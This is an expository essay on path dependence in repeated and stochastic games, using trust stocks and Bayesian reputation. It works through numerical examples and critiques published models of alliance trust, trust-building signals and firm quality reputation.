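# Path dependence and multiple long-run equilibria in repeated games with trust or reputation

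## Repeated games, states that carry the past, and two kinds of multiplicity

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same choice every period and can take account of what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to study price-fixing among firms, dealings between companies and their suppliers, and the credibility of governments. In many such relationships, the past also changes what the players can earn today, for example through trust between two partners or a shop's reputation among its customers. Game theorists treat trust or reputation as a state, meaning a quantity that carries over from one period to the next and affects payoffs.

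Some games with a state of this kind can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and the starting point can decide which. Two pairs of partners with the same incentives and patience may end up cooperating at very different levels because one pair began with a little more trust. This is called path dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on the starting state or on early events, and the effect does not fade. Other mechanisms can produce similar-looking gaps, so the subject needs fairly exact terms. A game with no state is the easiest place to start.

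### A prisoner's dilemma, played once and played without end

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), lecture slides by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
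| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the game is played only once, defection is better whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. So both players defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

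The same two players now meet in every period, with no final period. Each multiplies next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, that measures patience. A payoff of 2 in every period is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Suppose both players use the grim trigger strategy, in which each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. A player who sticks to it gets 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 today and 0 in every later period, because the other player then always defects and the best reply is to defect as well. Cooperation therefore holds if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. With δ = 0.5, a player gets 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so cooperation holds. With δ = 0.25, cooperating yields only about 2.67, so cooperation fails.

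The result is more fragile when players cannot see each other's actions. In Wolitzky's version, they see only a good or a bad signal about their joint effort. The good signal comes with probability p if both cooperate and with a lower probability q if one of them defects. Grim trigger then requires δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1, which reduces to the earlier threshold of δ ≥ 1/3 when p = 1 and q = 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, players need a discount factor of about 0.59. Even if they are that patient, a bad signal eventually arrives by chance, and both players defect forever.

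Grim trigger is only one equilibrium among many. Permanent defection is another, however patient the players are. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved how wide the range is. Take any average payoffs that the players could produce by some mix of actions, and that give each player more than the worst the others can force on them. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers those payoffs, with punishments that the players would really want to carry out. (With three or more players the theorem needs an extra technical condition.)

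In the game above, the worst that one player can force on the other is 0. Patient players can therefore sustain averages of 2 each, 1 each, or 2.5 for one and 0.5 for the other. They get the uneven split if both cooperate half of the time and, in the other half, one player defects while the other still cooperates. The range of sustainable averages can also widen suddenly as δ rises. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and many more appear at exactly 1/2.

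Multiple equilibria are a problem in repeated games even before trust is added to the model. The folk theorem describes which outcomes patient players could sustain, but not which one will occur. Wolitzky notes that economists sometimes fill this gap by implicitly assuming that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

### Adding a state

Under grim trigger, yesterday's defection doesn't change today's payoff table. It matters only because each player expects the other to react to it. In a stochastic game, past actions can change the payoff table itself. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes them as the first general dynamic model of a game.

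A stochastic game has a set of states. In each state the players can take certain actions, and their payoffs depend on both the state and the actions. A transition rule determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and actions. For example, the state could be a level of trust from 0 to 10, with joint projects earning more at higher levels. The level rises by one when both players cooperate and falls by three after a defection.

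A state does not by itself reduce the number of equilibria, because players can still reward and punish each other based on the whole history, and folk theorems exist for many games with a state too. Much of the literature therefore focuses on Markov strategies, in which a player's action depends only on the current state. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player uses a Markov strategy that is a best reply to the others' strategies from every state, including states that play would never reach.

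Under this restriction, the only Markov perfect equilibrium of the plain prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. Without a state, every period looks the same, so a Markov strategy cannot respond to past play, which rules out grim trigger. Any cooperation in a Markov perfect equilibrium of a game with trust has to work through the state. A player cooperates today because that changes the level of trust, and with it what both players will earn and do tomorrow.

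Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend the restriction because it often cuts many equilibria down to a few and makes models easier to estimate from data. It also gives the simplest behaviour that is still rational, since nobody pays attention to an event merely because others do. They do not dismiss more complicated strategies, and they quote the economist Ariel Rubinstein's objection that believing in a simple strategy can lead to odd expectations. If a bargainer whose supposed strategy is to demand half of a surplus has instead demanded 60 per cent seventeen times in a row, the other side must still expect a demand for half the next time.

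They answer that Rubinstein has in mind a game where players are unsure what the others want. In such a game, beliefs about the other player change with experience, and the right version of the concept allows for that. This reply is reasonable, but a result about Markov perfect equilibria still need not cover partners who hold a grudge over something that no longer affects anyone's payoff.

### How an equilibrium moves the state

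In a given equilibrium, the state in each period determines the players' actions, and those actions determine the next state. Suppose that in some equilibrium of the earlier example, with trust levels from 0 to 10, both players cooperate at level 6 or above and defect below it. Partners who start at 6 go to 7, then 8, and eventually reach 10, while partners who start at 5 drop to 2 and then to 0.

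A diagram can show the general case, with today's trust on the horizontal axis and tomorrow's on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Trust stays the same at points on the diagonal. In this example, the equilibrium produces an S-shaped curve that crosses the diagonal at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Trust rises where the curve lies above the diagonal and falls where it lies below.

Trust that starts between 0.5 and 0.9 rises towards 0.9, and trust that starts above 0.9 falls back to it. Trust that starts below 0.5 ends up at 0.2. The basin of a long-run level, here 0.2 or 0.9, is the set of starting points from which play reaches it. The threshold between the two basins is 0.5, so the basin of 0.9 is everything above 0.5. A single piece of bad luck has a permanent effect if it takes trust from 0.55 to 0.45, but not if it takes trust from 0.8 to 0.6.

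Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, draw this picture for a model of economic geography in which the state is the share of the population living in one of two places. The same logic applies to trust.

If random events keep disturbing the state, a long-run level is a range of values that the state keeps visiting rather than a single point. The disturbances may also move the state from one range to another. A process is ergodic if it has the same long-run distribution of states whatever the starting point. Suppose trust is either high or low, and in each period high trust collapses with probability 1 per cent while low trust recovers with probability 0.5 per cent. Over a very long time, trust is high in a third of the periods, whatever its starting level. But a pair that starts with low trust waits 200 periods on average for its first recovery, so an observer with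 50 periods of data could easily conclude that low trust was permanent.

According to the political scientist Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006), a process has a unique long-run distribution if it has finitely many states, a transition rule that never changes, and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other. Page uses "ergodic" only for the last condition. A Markov perfect equilibrium of a game with finitely many trust levels and fixed rules meets the first two. The starting level can then have a permanent effect only if some levels can't be reached from others. If small accidents can move trust from any level to any other, the effect of the starting level eventually fades, though this may take a very long time.

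### Path dependence, persistence and several equilibria

Persistence means that the effects of past events fade slowly. In the diagram, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at a slope close to 1. If the slope is 0.95, a gap between two partnerships shrinks by 5 per cent each period, so about half of it remains after 14 periods and 8 per cent after 50. If the slope is 0.5, hardly anything remains after ten periods. In both cases the starting point eventually stops mattering, which distinguishes persistence from path dependence.

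Page illustrates the same difference with coloured balls. An urn holds one maroon and one brown ball. In the Polya process, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere depending on the draws, perhaps at 63 per cent in one run and 80 per cent in another. In the Balancing process, the added ball has the opposite colour. Early draws still change the odds of the next draw, but the share always comes back to one half.

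The next draw depends on the past in both urns, which Page calls outcome dependence. The long-run distribution depends on the past only in the Polya process, which Page calls equilibrium dependence. Equilibrium dependence is close to what path dependence means in the study of trust and reputation. Page, however, uses "path-dependent" to mean that the order of past events can matter. The Polya process is not path-dependent in this sense, because only the number of balls of each colour matters.

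Page also argues against the common assumption that self-reinforcement implies path dependence. In one of the examples, both colours reinforce themselves, but brown does so much more strongly and takes over in every run. Similarly, evidence that trust encourages cooperation and that cooperation builds trust does not establish that there are two long-run levels of trust. For that, the feedback has to be strong enough in the right places for the curve to cross the diagonal more than once.

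Everything so far concerns one equilibrium and its curve. A game can also have multiple equilibria in the sense of the folk theorem, meaning several self-consistent ways of playing from the same starting state, each with its own curve. *Reputation in Markets* (2024), the slides for another of Wolitzky's lectures, gives an example from a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. A firm is either competent or inept, customers see only the quality of past work, and the firm's type is occasionally redrawn at random. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is a Markov perfect equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard, because customers expect effort from competent firms and pay more for a better reputation. There is also one in which no firm ever works hard, because customers expect no effort and pay the same whatever the firm's reputation, so effort earns nothing. Both equilibria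 can start from the same initial reputation, and in both its influence gradually disappears as types are redrawn.

A model can also have a unique equilibrium from each starting point but several stable long-run outcomes. In Allen and Donaldson's model, people are drawn to places that are populous now and to places that were populous in the past. If the pull of current population is weak enough relative to the differences in people's tastes for places, the equilibrium from each starting point is unique. The combined pull of current and past population can still be strong enough to create several stable long-run outcomes, in which case the starting point determines which one is reached. Some games have both multiple equilibria and multiple long-run outcomes within one equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a model of product quality in which a firm's reputation ends at the top or at the bottom within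 a single equilibrium, and in which some parameters give a continuum of equilibria with different thresholds.

The difference affects what can help a group stuck with low trust. If the group is in the low basin of its only equilibrium, changing expectations alone will not help, and something has to push trust past the threshold. If it is playing the worse of two equilibria, new expectations could be enough, without a change in the state. If low trust is a case of slow persistence, the group will recover without help.

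### Trust as a stock, reputation as a belief

The state in these models can be one of two things. The first is a trust stock, such as the level from 0 to 10, which rises after cooperation and falls after defection by a fixed rule. The modeller sets this rule in advance, so it is the same in every equilibrium, and only the players' actions differ.

Reputation is what others believe about a player's type, quality or likely conduct, given what they have seen. They update this belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose customers think a shop is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful shop does a good job 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent. One good job raises the probability that the shop is careful from 50 to 64 per cent, while one bad job lowers it from 50 to 17 per cent.

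How far the belief moves depends on what customers expect each kind of shop to do. If they thought careful shops had stopped trying and did no better than careless ones, a good job would not be evidence of the shop's type, and the belief would stay at 50 per cent. With reputation, the rule that updates the state is therefore part of the equilibrium, and expectations affect both what players do and what others learn from it. Once customers are certain of a shop's type, no further evidence can change their belief under Bayes' rule, so if the type can never change, the reputation cannot move again.

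Reputation models often pair a long-run player, who stays in the game and cares about the future, with a series of short-run players, who each play once and care only about that period. The usual example is a firm and its passing customers. The short-run player needs a reason to trust when they expect good conduct. Customers, for instance, buy the expensive version of a product only if they think the firm has put in effort. The prisoner's dilemma above would not work here, because a short-run player would defect whatever they expected of the other side.

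Such games have their own folk theorem, and reputation narrows the range of equilibrium payoffs it allows. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) starts from a 1989 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Suppose customers give some positive probability, however small, to the firm being a behavioural type (a player who always acts in one fixed way, whatever the incentives) that always makes the effort. A sufficiently patient ordinary firm can copy this type, so in every equilibrium it earns at least about as much as it would if it could bind itself to make the effort for ever.

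That determines the firm's payoff much more precisely than its behaviour. Li and Pei show that the share of periods in which a patient firm makes the effort, with earlier periods weighted more heavily, can be anywhere from a lower limit to 100 per cent, depending on the equilibrium. This lower limit is always below 100 per cent in the games they study, so even a very patient firm with a reputation to protect may shirk some of the time.

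## How a trust stock can produce a high and a low long-run level

Whether a trust stock has two long-run levels depends largely on how fast trust falls compared with how fast it rises. A small made-up example shows why.

### One partner deciding alone

In a model of a business relationship, one partner's conduct determines the level of trust, T, which lies between 0 and 1. That partner earns T in each period, perhaps because suppliers offer better terms when trust is high. Cooperating costs the partner c in that period, and defecting costs nothing.

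After cooperation, trust moves from T to 0.9T + 0.1, which closes a tenth of the gap to full trust. After defection, it falls to 0.7T. From 0.5, for example, trust rises to 0.55 after cooperation and falls to 0.35 after defection. The discount factor is 0.95.

Start with the two simplest plans. If the partner always cooperates, trust after t periods is 1 − (1 − T) × 0.9^t. The discounted earnings add up to 20 − 6.897(1 − T) and the discounted costs to 20c, so the plan is worth

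6.897T + (0.655 − c)/0.05.

A partner who always defects has no costs and earns T, then 0.7T, then 0.49T and so on. With discounting, this is worth T/(1 − 0.95 × 0.7), or about 2.985T.

The table gives both values when cooperation costs 0.75.

| Starting trust | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 | 3.62 | 2.39 |
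| 1 | 5.00 | 2.99 |

The two plans are worth the same at T ≈ 0.485. This suggests the rule that the partner cooperates when trust is above 0.485 and defects when it is below. The partner could also follow many other plans, such as letting trust fall for a while and then rebuilding it. None of them does better than the rule if the rule satisfies the Bellman condition, which requires that, from every level of trust, the partner cannot gain by departing from the rule for one period and then returning to it.

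Suppose the partner defects once when trust is above 0.485. If trust drops below 0.485, the partner defects in every later period under the rule, so the result is the same as always defecting, which is worth less than continuing to cooperate. If trust stays above 0.485, it must have started at 0.693 or more. The partner gains 0.75 by defecting, but next period's trust is 0.2T + 0.1 lower than it would have been after cooperating. Each unit of trust is worth 6.897 to a partner who goes on cooperating, so the loss is at least 0.95 × 6.897 × 0.239, or about 1.56, which is more than the gain.

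Now suppose trust is below 0.485 and the partner cooperates once. If this lifts trust above 0.485, the partner will keep cooperating, which is worth less than always defecting when trust starts below 0.485. If it does not, trust started below 0.428, and the extra trust will fade because the partner goes back to defecting. A unit of trust is worth 2.985 to a partner who will defect forever, and cooperating once leaves next period's trust at most 0.186 higher than defecting would. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain is at most 0.95 × 2.985 × 0.186, or about 0.53, which is less than the 0.75 the partner gives up by cooperating.

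The rule is therefore optimal, and it is the only optimal rule unless trust is exactly 0.485, where the two plans tie. Trust that starts above 0.485 rises towards 1, and trust that starts below it falls towards 0. Starting at 0.5, trust reaches about 0.83 after ten periods. Starting at 0.45, it is below 0.08 after five. A small difference in starting trust has a permanent effect even though the only decision maker knows everything and has nobody to coordinate with.

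Temporary help can have a permanent effect for the same reason. Suppose trust is 0.2 and an outsider pays the cost of cooperation for a few periods. After four periods trust has reached 0.475, so when the payments stop the partner defects and trust goes back to 0. After five periods it has reached 0.528, and the partner carries on cooperating unaided. (Random shocks to trust, which the example leaves out, could push it across the line too.)

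The S-shaped curve described earlier crossed the diagonal at its threshold, but the curve in this example jumps over the diagonal. Next period's trust is about 0.34 if trust is just below 0.485 and about 0.54 if it is just above, so trust could not stay at the threshold. The same can happen in growth models in which a country's capital can end at a low or a high level. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2015), in *Critical Capital Stock in a Continuous-Time Growth Model*, point out that the critical level in such a model need not be a steady state, which makes it hard to locate. Thresholds also arise outside growth models. Deissenberg, Feichtinger and colleagues, in *History Dependence and Global Dynamics in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, review a large literature on single decision makers whose best plan depends on where they start. Most of it relies on production functions with a stretch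 of increasing returns, or on externalities or market imperfections, but they add that the effect can also occur without any of these, in well-behaved concave problems.

### Why the starting point matters

The example has two long-run levels only when c, the cost of cooperation, is between 0.655 and 0.851. In that range, the long-run level depends on where trust starts. Below 0.655, building trust is worthwhile even from 0, so trust always rises to 1. Above 0.851, maintaining trust is not worthwhile even from 1, so trust always falls to 0.

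Patience matters in the same way. With c at 0.75, there are two long-run levels if the discount factor is between about 0.909 and 0.968. Within this range, the threshold falls quickly as the discount factor rises, from about 0.90 at a discount factor of 0.92 to 0.485 at 0.95 and 0.26 at 0.96. Two partners whose discount factors differ by a few hundredths could therefore start with the same trust and end up at opposite extremes, and an observer might wrongly attribute this to a difference in their history.

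Both cost limits come from the speed at which trust moves. Suppose cooperation closes a share b of the gap to full trust, and defection destroys a share d of the existing trust. In the example b is 0.1 and d is 0.3. Building trust from 0 pays if c is less than

δb/(1 − δ(1 − b)),

and keeping it at 1 pays if c is less than

δd/(1 − δ(1 − d)).

The two limits are 0.655 and 0.851 in the example. The second is higher than the first only if d is greater than b, so two long-run levels can exist only if trust falls faster than it rises.

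The reason is that cooperation then has a larger effect when there is more trust. Cooperating instead of defecting raises next period's trust by b + (d − b)T. In the example this is 0.1 + 0.2T, so a partner with no trust gains 0.1 by cooperating, and a partner with full trust avoids losing 0.3. Trust also fades more slowly for a partner who keeps cooperating, which is why a unit of it was worth 6.897 under the plan to cooperate and 2.985 under the plan to defect. A partner who already has trust therefore has more reason to maintain it.

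If trust rises and falls at the same rate, the term with T disappears. Cooperation then makes the same difference at every level, so a partner who finds it worthwhile anywhere finds it worthwhile everywhere. If trust rises faster than it falls, the incentive is strongest when trust is low and weakest when it is high. The partner repairs trust when it is scarce and lives off it when it is plentiful. These are the results for different speeds, with c still at 0.75 and the discount factor at 0.95:

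| Share of the gap closed by cooperation | Share of trust lost by defection | Where trust ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1 from above 0.485, 0 from below |
| 10% | 10% | 0 from every start |
| 30% | 30% | 1 from every start |
| 30% | 10% | Between about 0.57 and 0.75 from every start |

In the last row, the partner cooperates when trust is below about 0.64 and defects when it is higher, so trust fluctuates around that level. Partners who start with trust at 0.1 and 0.9 end up in the same range.

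Long-run trust tends to depend on its starting level when the incentive to cooperate rises with trust, and to converge to a single level when the incentive falls with trust. The same contrast determines what happens to reputations, depending on whether customers learn mainly from good news or from bad news. Rising incentives produce two long-run levels only if the cost of cooperation also lies between the value of cooperating at the lowest level of trust and its value at the highest. In the first row of the table, a cost of 0.6 would lead everybody to full trust.

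A model of lake pollution has a similar middle range, in which there are two long-run states. In *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025), a lake under the best possible management always ends up clear when the model's cost parameter is high and polluted when it is low. At values in between, it can end up in either state, depending on which side of a boundary it starts. The paper also describes starting points at which two different plans are equally good but both eventually lead to the same clear state. A tie between plans therefore shows that there are two long-run levels only if the plans lead to different states.

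### Two partners who share the trust

Now suppose that two partners share one level of trust, T. Each earns T in every period and decides separately whether to cooperate, which lowers that partner's payoff by 0.75. Trust moves to 0.9T + 0.1 if both cooperate and to 0.7T if either defects.

No equilibrium has any cooperation when trust is below 0.485. Cooperating is worth most to one partner when the other always cooperates. In that case, the first partner alone controls the level of trust and faces the problem worked out above, where cooperating below 0.485 is a mistake. Promises and punishments don't change this. A partner who always defects gets 2.985T whatever the other does, so no punishment can push their payoff below that, and no reward for cooperating from such a low level is worth more. The result therefore holds for strategies that use the full history, such as grim trigger, as well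 as those that depend only on the current state.

Above 0.485, there are many equilibria. Suppose both partners cooperate when trust is at least 0.7 and defect when it is lower. At 0.6, each expects the other to defect, so trust will fall anyway and giving up 0.75 to cooperate would be a waste. At 0.8, each expects the other to cooperate for as long as trust stays high, and the one-partner calculation shows that cooperating is then better than defecting. The same argument works for any threshold from 0.485 to 1. Never cooperating is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

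A threshold of 0.4 does not work. At a trust level of 0.45, each partner would get 1.21 from joint cooperation but 1.34 from defecting forever, so both would defect even though each expected the other to cooperate.

A pair that starts with trust of 0.6 could therefore do well or badly, depending on what the partners expect. If both expect cooperation from 0.5 upwards, trust rises to 1 and each gets a discounted total of 2.24. If both expect it only from 0.7 upwards, trust falls to 0 and each gets 1.79. Both would prefer the lower threshold, but neither can bring it about alone. Expectations matter only above a minimum level of trust. A pair whose history has left it at 0.3 is below that level and cannot cooperate whatever the partners expect. Once both pairs have lost their trust, an outsider cannot tell which of them would have cooperated under different expectations.

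Expectations alone can also produce a high and a low long-run level. *The Build-up of Cooperative Behavior among Non-cooperative Agents* (Benchekroun and Long, 2006) models identical people who contribute to a public good. Their contributions build up a "stock of cooperation", which decays as they forget. The stock does not directly affect anyone's payoff, so people respond to it only because others do. Maskin and Tirole wanted their version of Markov perfect equilibrium to exclude this kind of behaviour.

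Benchekroun and Long find a continuum of equilibria, each with its own long-run level of contributions. The highest of these levels lies strictly between what people would give in a one-off game and what would be best for the group. Two identical societies can end up with different levels of public goods if one conditions its behaviour on the stock and the other ignores it. Within a given equilibrium, contributions converge to the same level from above and from below, so a society's starting stock has no lasting effect. The one-partner example, by contrast, had a single optimal plan and two long-run levels.

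### Trust between allied firms

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, propose a much richer model of organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, such as two carmakers that share parts but sell rival cars. They state that the game may have several equilibria with different long-run levels of cooperation, and that the initial level of trust determines which one the players reach.

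In each period, player i chooses how much to invest in the relationship and compares the partner's investment a_j with a baseline, meaning the investment normally expected of that partner. The comparison gives a signal s between −1 and 1, which is positive if the partner did more than the baseline and negative if the partner did less. Three rules then follow:

- Trust T rises by λ₊ · s · (1 − T) · (1 − R) after a positive signal. After a negative one, it falls by λ₋ · |s| · T · (1 + ξD).
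- Reputation damage R rises by μ · |s| · (1 − R) after a negative signal. It also fades by a fixed share, typically 3 per cent, in every period.
- Player i's payoff for the period is a basic payoff from the joint business plus a reciprocity term, ρ · T · (a_j − baseline) · a_i.

D measures how much player i depends on the partner, and the Greek letters are constants. Typically λ₊ is 0.10 and λ₋ is 0.30. With the strongest possible signals, no reputation damage and no dependence, trust rises by a tenth of its gap to 1 after cooperation and falls by 30 per cent after defection. The worked example uses these rates.

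Pant and Yu's intuition for their claim is that high initial trust leads to cooperation, which builds more trust, while low initial trust prevents cooperation and so keeps trust low. They do not prove the claim, and in their proposition they say only that the game "may" have several equilibria. Their wording also confuses equilibria with long-run outcomes. The starting level of trust can determine which long-run outcome is reached within an equilibrium, but not which equilibrium is played.

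The worked example shows that the intuition can be right in a simpler game. Whether it is right in Pant and Yu's model depends on the payoffs, which are quite different. In the worked example, trust is worth money in itself. In their model, it matters only through the reciprocity term. If the partner invests exactly the baseline, a_j − baseline is zero, so the whole term is zero whatever the level of trust.

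Suppose the baseline for two identical partners is what each would invest if there were no reciprocity term. If one invests the baseline, the other's best choice for that period is also the baseline. The signal is then zero, so trust does not change. A pair that starts with trust of 0.1 and a pair that starts at 0.9 keep those levels forever but behave the same way, so the difference in trust has no effect.

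Suppose instead that the baseline is a little lower than what the partners would invest anyway. Then both invest more than the baseline at every level of trust, and trust rises from any starting point. If the baseline is a little higher, both invest less than the baseline, and trust falls from any starting point. More trust can widen the gap between investment and the baseline, but it doesn't change whether investment is above or below it. So under one-period incentives alone, pairs that start with different levels of trust still move in the same direction.

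An exception arises when the partners expect a lot from each other. The reciprocity term multiplies one partner's extra investment by the other's investment, so for large amounts it grows faster than the cost. If trust is high enough, each may want to invest far above the baseline because the other does. But the outcome close to the baseline can still be an equilibrium at the same level of trust, so which one occurs depends on what the partners expect, much as in the shared-trust example.

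Patient players might also invest more now to earn the partner's trust for later, which could produce the split Pant and Yu have in mind. Settling this would take a proof, or a numerical solution of the game for particular parameter values. Pant and Yu describe a suitable numerical method, which works backwards on a grid of trust levels.

Their main computational exercise covers 78,125 settings, every combination of five values for each of seven parameters. For each setting, a program runs the trust rule through fixed scenarios, such as a severe violation followed by 35 periods of cooperation. The players make no choices in these scenarios, so the exercise tests only the rule for updating trust, not equilibrium behavior. As expected, the strength of reciprocity, ρ, has a correlation of zero with every reported outcome, because it affects only the players' payoffs.

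Another of Pant and Yu's headline results, that trust falls about three times as fast as it rises, follows from their inputs. The figure is λ₋ divided by λ₊, and the input values are centred on 0.30 for λ₋ and 0.10 for λ₊, so the median had to be 3. They present it as a robust finding that matches research on human behaviour.

In Pant and Yu's equation, 1 − R multiplies the increase in trust, so it slows recovery without limiting how far trust can recover. As long as the partner keeps doing more than the baseline, each period closes part of the remaining gap to full trust, and recovery speeds up as the damage fades. Pant and Yu nevertheless call 1 − R a trust ceiling and argue that a damaged relationship can't return to its original state.

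Suppose trust is 0.80, D is 0.6, and the partner falls one unit short of the baseline once. With typical parameter values, trust drops to about 0.56. If the partner then exceeds the baseline by one unit in each of the next 35 periods, trust rises to about 0.94, higher than before the violation. The results of the exercise are similar. After 35 periods of cooperation, trust is at 111 per cent of its earlier level in the median setting, with a range from 79 to 117 per cent. By the paper's definition, anything above 100 per cent is complete recovery. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum recovery of 54 per cent after severe violations, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

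The follow-up by Pant and Yu (2026), *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, repeats the 54 per cent figure but changes the equation. Trust now rises in proportion to how far it is below 1 − R, and can't rise above that ceiling. But R still fades by about 3 per cent in each period without a violation, so it halves in about 23 periods and the ceiling moves back up towards 1. Under either equation, uninterrupted cooperation eventually restores trust, so the damage is persistent but not path-dependent. For the damage to be permanent, low trust would have to make the partners stop cooperating, and scripted scenarios can't show whether it would.

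The same limitation applies to the 2025 paper's case study of the Renault-Nissan alliance. Pant and Yu divide the alliance's history from 1999 to 2025 into five phases and enter a level of cooperation for each by hand. The worst phase follows the November 2018 arrest of Carlos Ghosn, whom Renault had sent to lead Nissan's turnaround. Simulated trust drops from about 1 to 0.15 in four quarters, then recovers to about 0.45 over the next 23 quarters.

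Pant and Yu give the model 49 out of 60 points for matching the documented history. They had no measurements of actual trust to compare it with, and they acknowledge that the model explained known events and did not predict them. If the firms kept cooperating as they do in the last phase, trust would rise above 0.95 within another 50 quarters under the published rule, so the simulated gap does not show a permanent loss.

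### When trust-building is a job for low trust

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Trust-Building Game*. In their model, one player must win another's trust by sending costly signals of good faith, as a new brand might offer guarantees to hesitant customers. Everybody can see the signals and there are no hidden types, so trust is again a stock and not a belief.

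Trust moves from T to λT + (1 − λ) after a signal and to λT without one, where λ measures the length of the second player's memory. Trust therefore rises and falls at the same rate, which is why the starting point did not matter in the worked example. The second player trusts whenever T is at least a fixed level θ. Sending a signal costs the first player c, and they earn R₁ > c when they send one and the second player trusts them.

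According to the main theorem, the first player should send signals only when trust is below some critical level. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman reason that the second player already cooperates when trust is high, so further signals waste money.

If the incentive to invest in trust falls as trust grows, as in the last row of the table of speeds, there can be only one long-run level. Trust rises whenever it is below the critical level and falls whenever it is above. With λ at 0.9 and a critical level of 0.5, trust would end up moving between 0.45 and 0.55 wherever it started, so a brand with a bad start would become indistinguishable from one with a good start.

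The theorem does not fit the payoffs in the model. The first player earns R₁ only in periods when they signal. When trust is at or above θ, signalling earns them R₁ − c, which is positive, and raises future trust. If they don't signal, they earn nothing and trust falls. The player therefore always does better by signalling when trust is at or above θ, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. The published proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that the advantage of signalling shrinks as trust rises.

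The model's stated payoffs lead to a different answer. Above θ, the first player always sends signals and trust rises towards 1. Below θ, they have to lose c for n periods before the second player starts to trust them, which is worthwhile only if δⁿR₁ is greater than c.

Take θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, two values that Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman use in a simulation, and add R₁ = 1, c = 0.75 and δ = 0.95. The first player is then willing to pay for at most five periods. Five signals are enough to reach 0.5 from a starting level of about 0.153 or more. Above that level trust ends at 1, and below it the player gives up and trust goes to 0. The model has two long-run levels after all, provided that the second player sticks to the fixed rule. (It is not clear why they would. Trusting never costs the second player anything in this model, so they have no reason to hold back when trust is low.)

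The theorem becomes much more plausible if the first player earns R₁ whenever they are trusted, whether or not they signal in that period. With the same numbers, building trust is then worthwhile even from 0, which takes seven signals. After that, the player signals only when trust would otherwise fall below 0.5, and trust stays between 0.5 and 0.6. A player who already has trust can keep earning R₁ for a while without signalling, so the incentive to signal is weakest when trust is highest. With the published payoffs and the same rule for how trust changes, the player has to keep signalling to benefit from being trusted, so high trust makes signalling more attractive.

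## Reputation as a belief about quality: good news and bad news

A firm's reputation, unlike a trust stock, depends on what its customers believe. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) found that the long-run course of a reputation depends on the kind of news customers receive. If occasional successes prove that a product is good, the reputation rises and falls in cycles, and its starting level has no lasting effect. If occasional failures prove that a product is bad, the reputation ends at the top or the bottom, and its starting level helps determine which.

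Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's (2009) working paper of the same title, revised in January 2010, contains short proofs of the main results.

### A firm that builds quality

A firm sells a product that is either good or bad at any moment. Customers value a good product at 1 per unit of time and a bad one at 0. The firm chooses an investment level η between 0 and 1, which costs cη per unit of time.

Quality stays the same between shocks, which arrive λ times per unit of time on average. Each shock makes the old product obsolete, and its replacement is good with probability η, whatever the old product's quality. A firm that invests fully will therefore have a good product after the next shock, and one that invests nothing ("shirks") will have a bad one. Wolitzky calls this set-up strange but easy to work with. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also offer a more natural reading, in which the firm sees each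 new technology arrive and decides whether to adopt it at a cost of c/λ.

Customers see public news about the product but not its quality or the firm's investment. The firm's reputation x is the probability customers assign to the product being good. The firm charges what customers expect the product to be worth, so it earns x − cη per unit of time. It discounts future profits at an interest rate r, so a higher r means a less patient firm.

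Two things move the reputation:

change in x per unit of time = λ(η̃ − x) + the effect of news.

Here η̃ is the investment that customers expect from a firm with reputation x. Suppose x is 0.4 and λ is 1. If customers expect full investment, the first term is +0.6, because they expect any shock to produce a good product. If they expect none, it is −0.4. The firm's actual investment does not appear in this term because customers cannot see it. Investment can affect reputation only by changing quality, which then changes the news.

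To decide whether to invest, the firm compares the cost with the chance of a shock times what the shock could bring. Let Δ(x) be the value of quality, meaning how much more a firm with reputation x is worth if its product is good than if it is bad. The firm invests fully when

λΔ(x) > c

and not at all when λΔ(x) < c. Current quality has no influence on the decision, because the next shock will wipe it out.

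### Why quality is worth anything

Customers pay for reputation rather than quality itself, so quality is valuable to a firm only through its effect on future reputation. Suppose two firms have the same reputation x, but one has a good product and the other a bad one. Both charge x today and face the same investment costs, so their current profits are equal. Over the next short interval, the good product will generate better news on average. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call the expected gain from this better news the reputational dividend, D(x).

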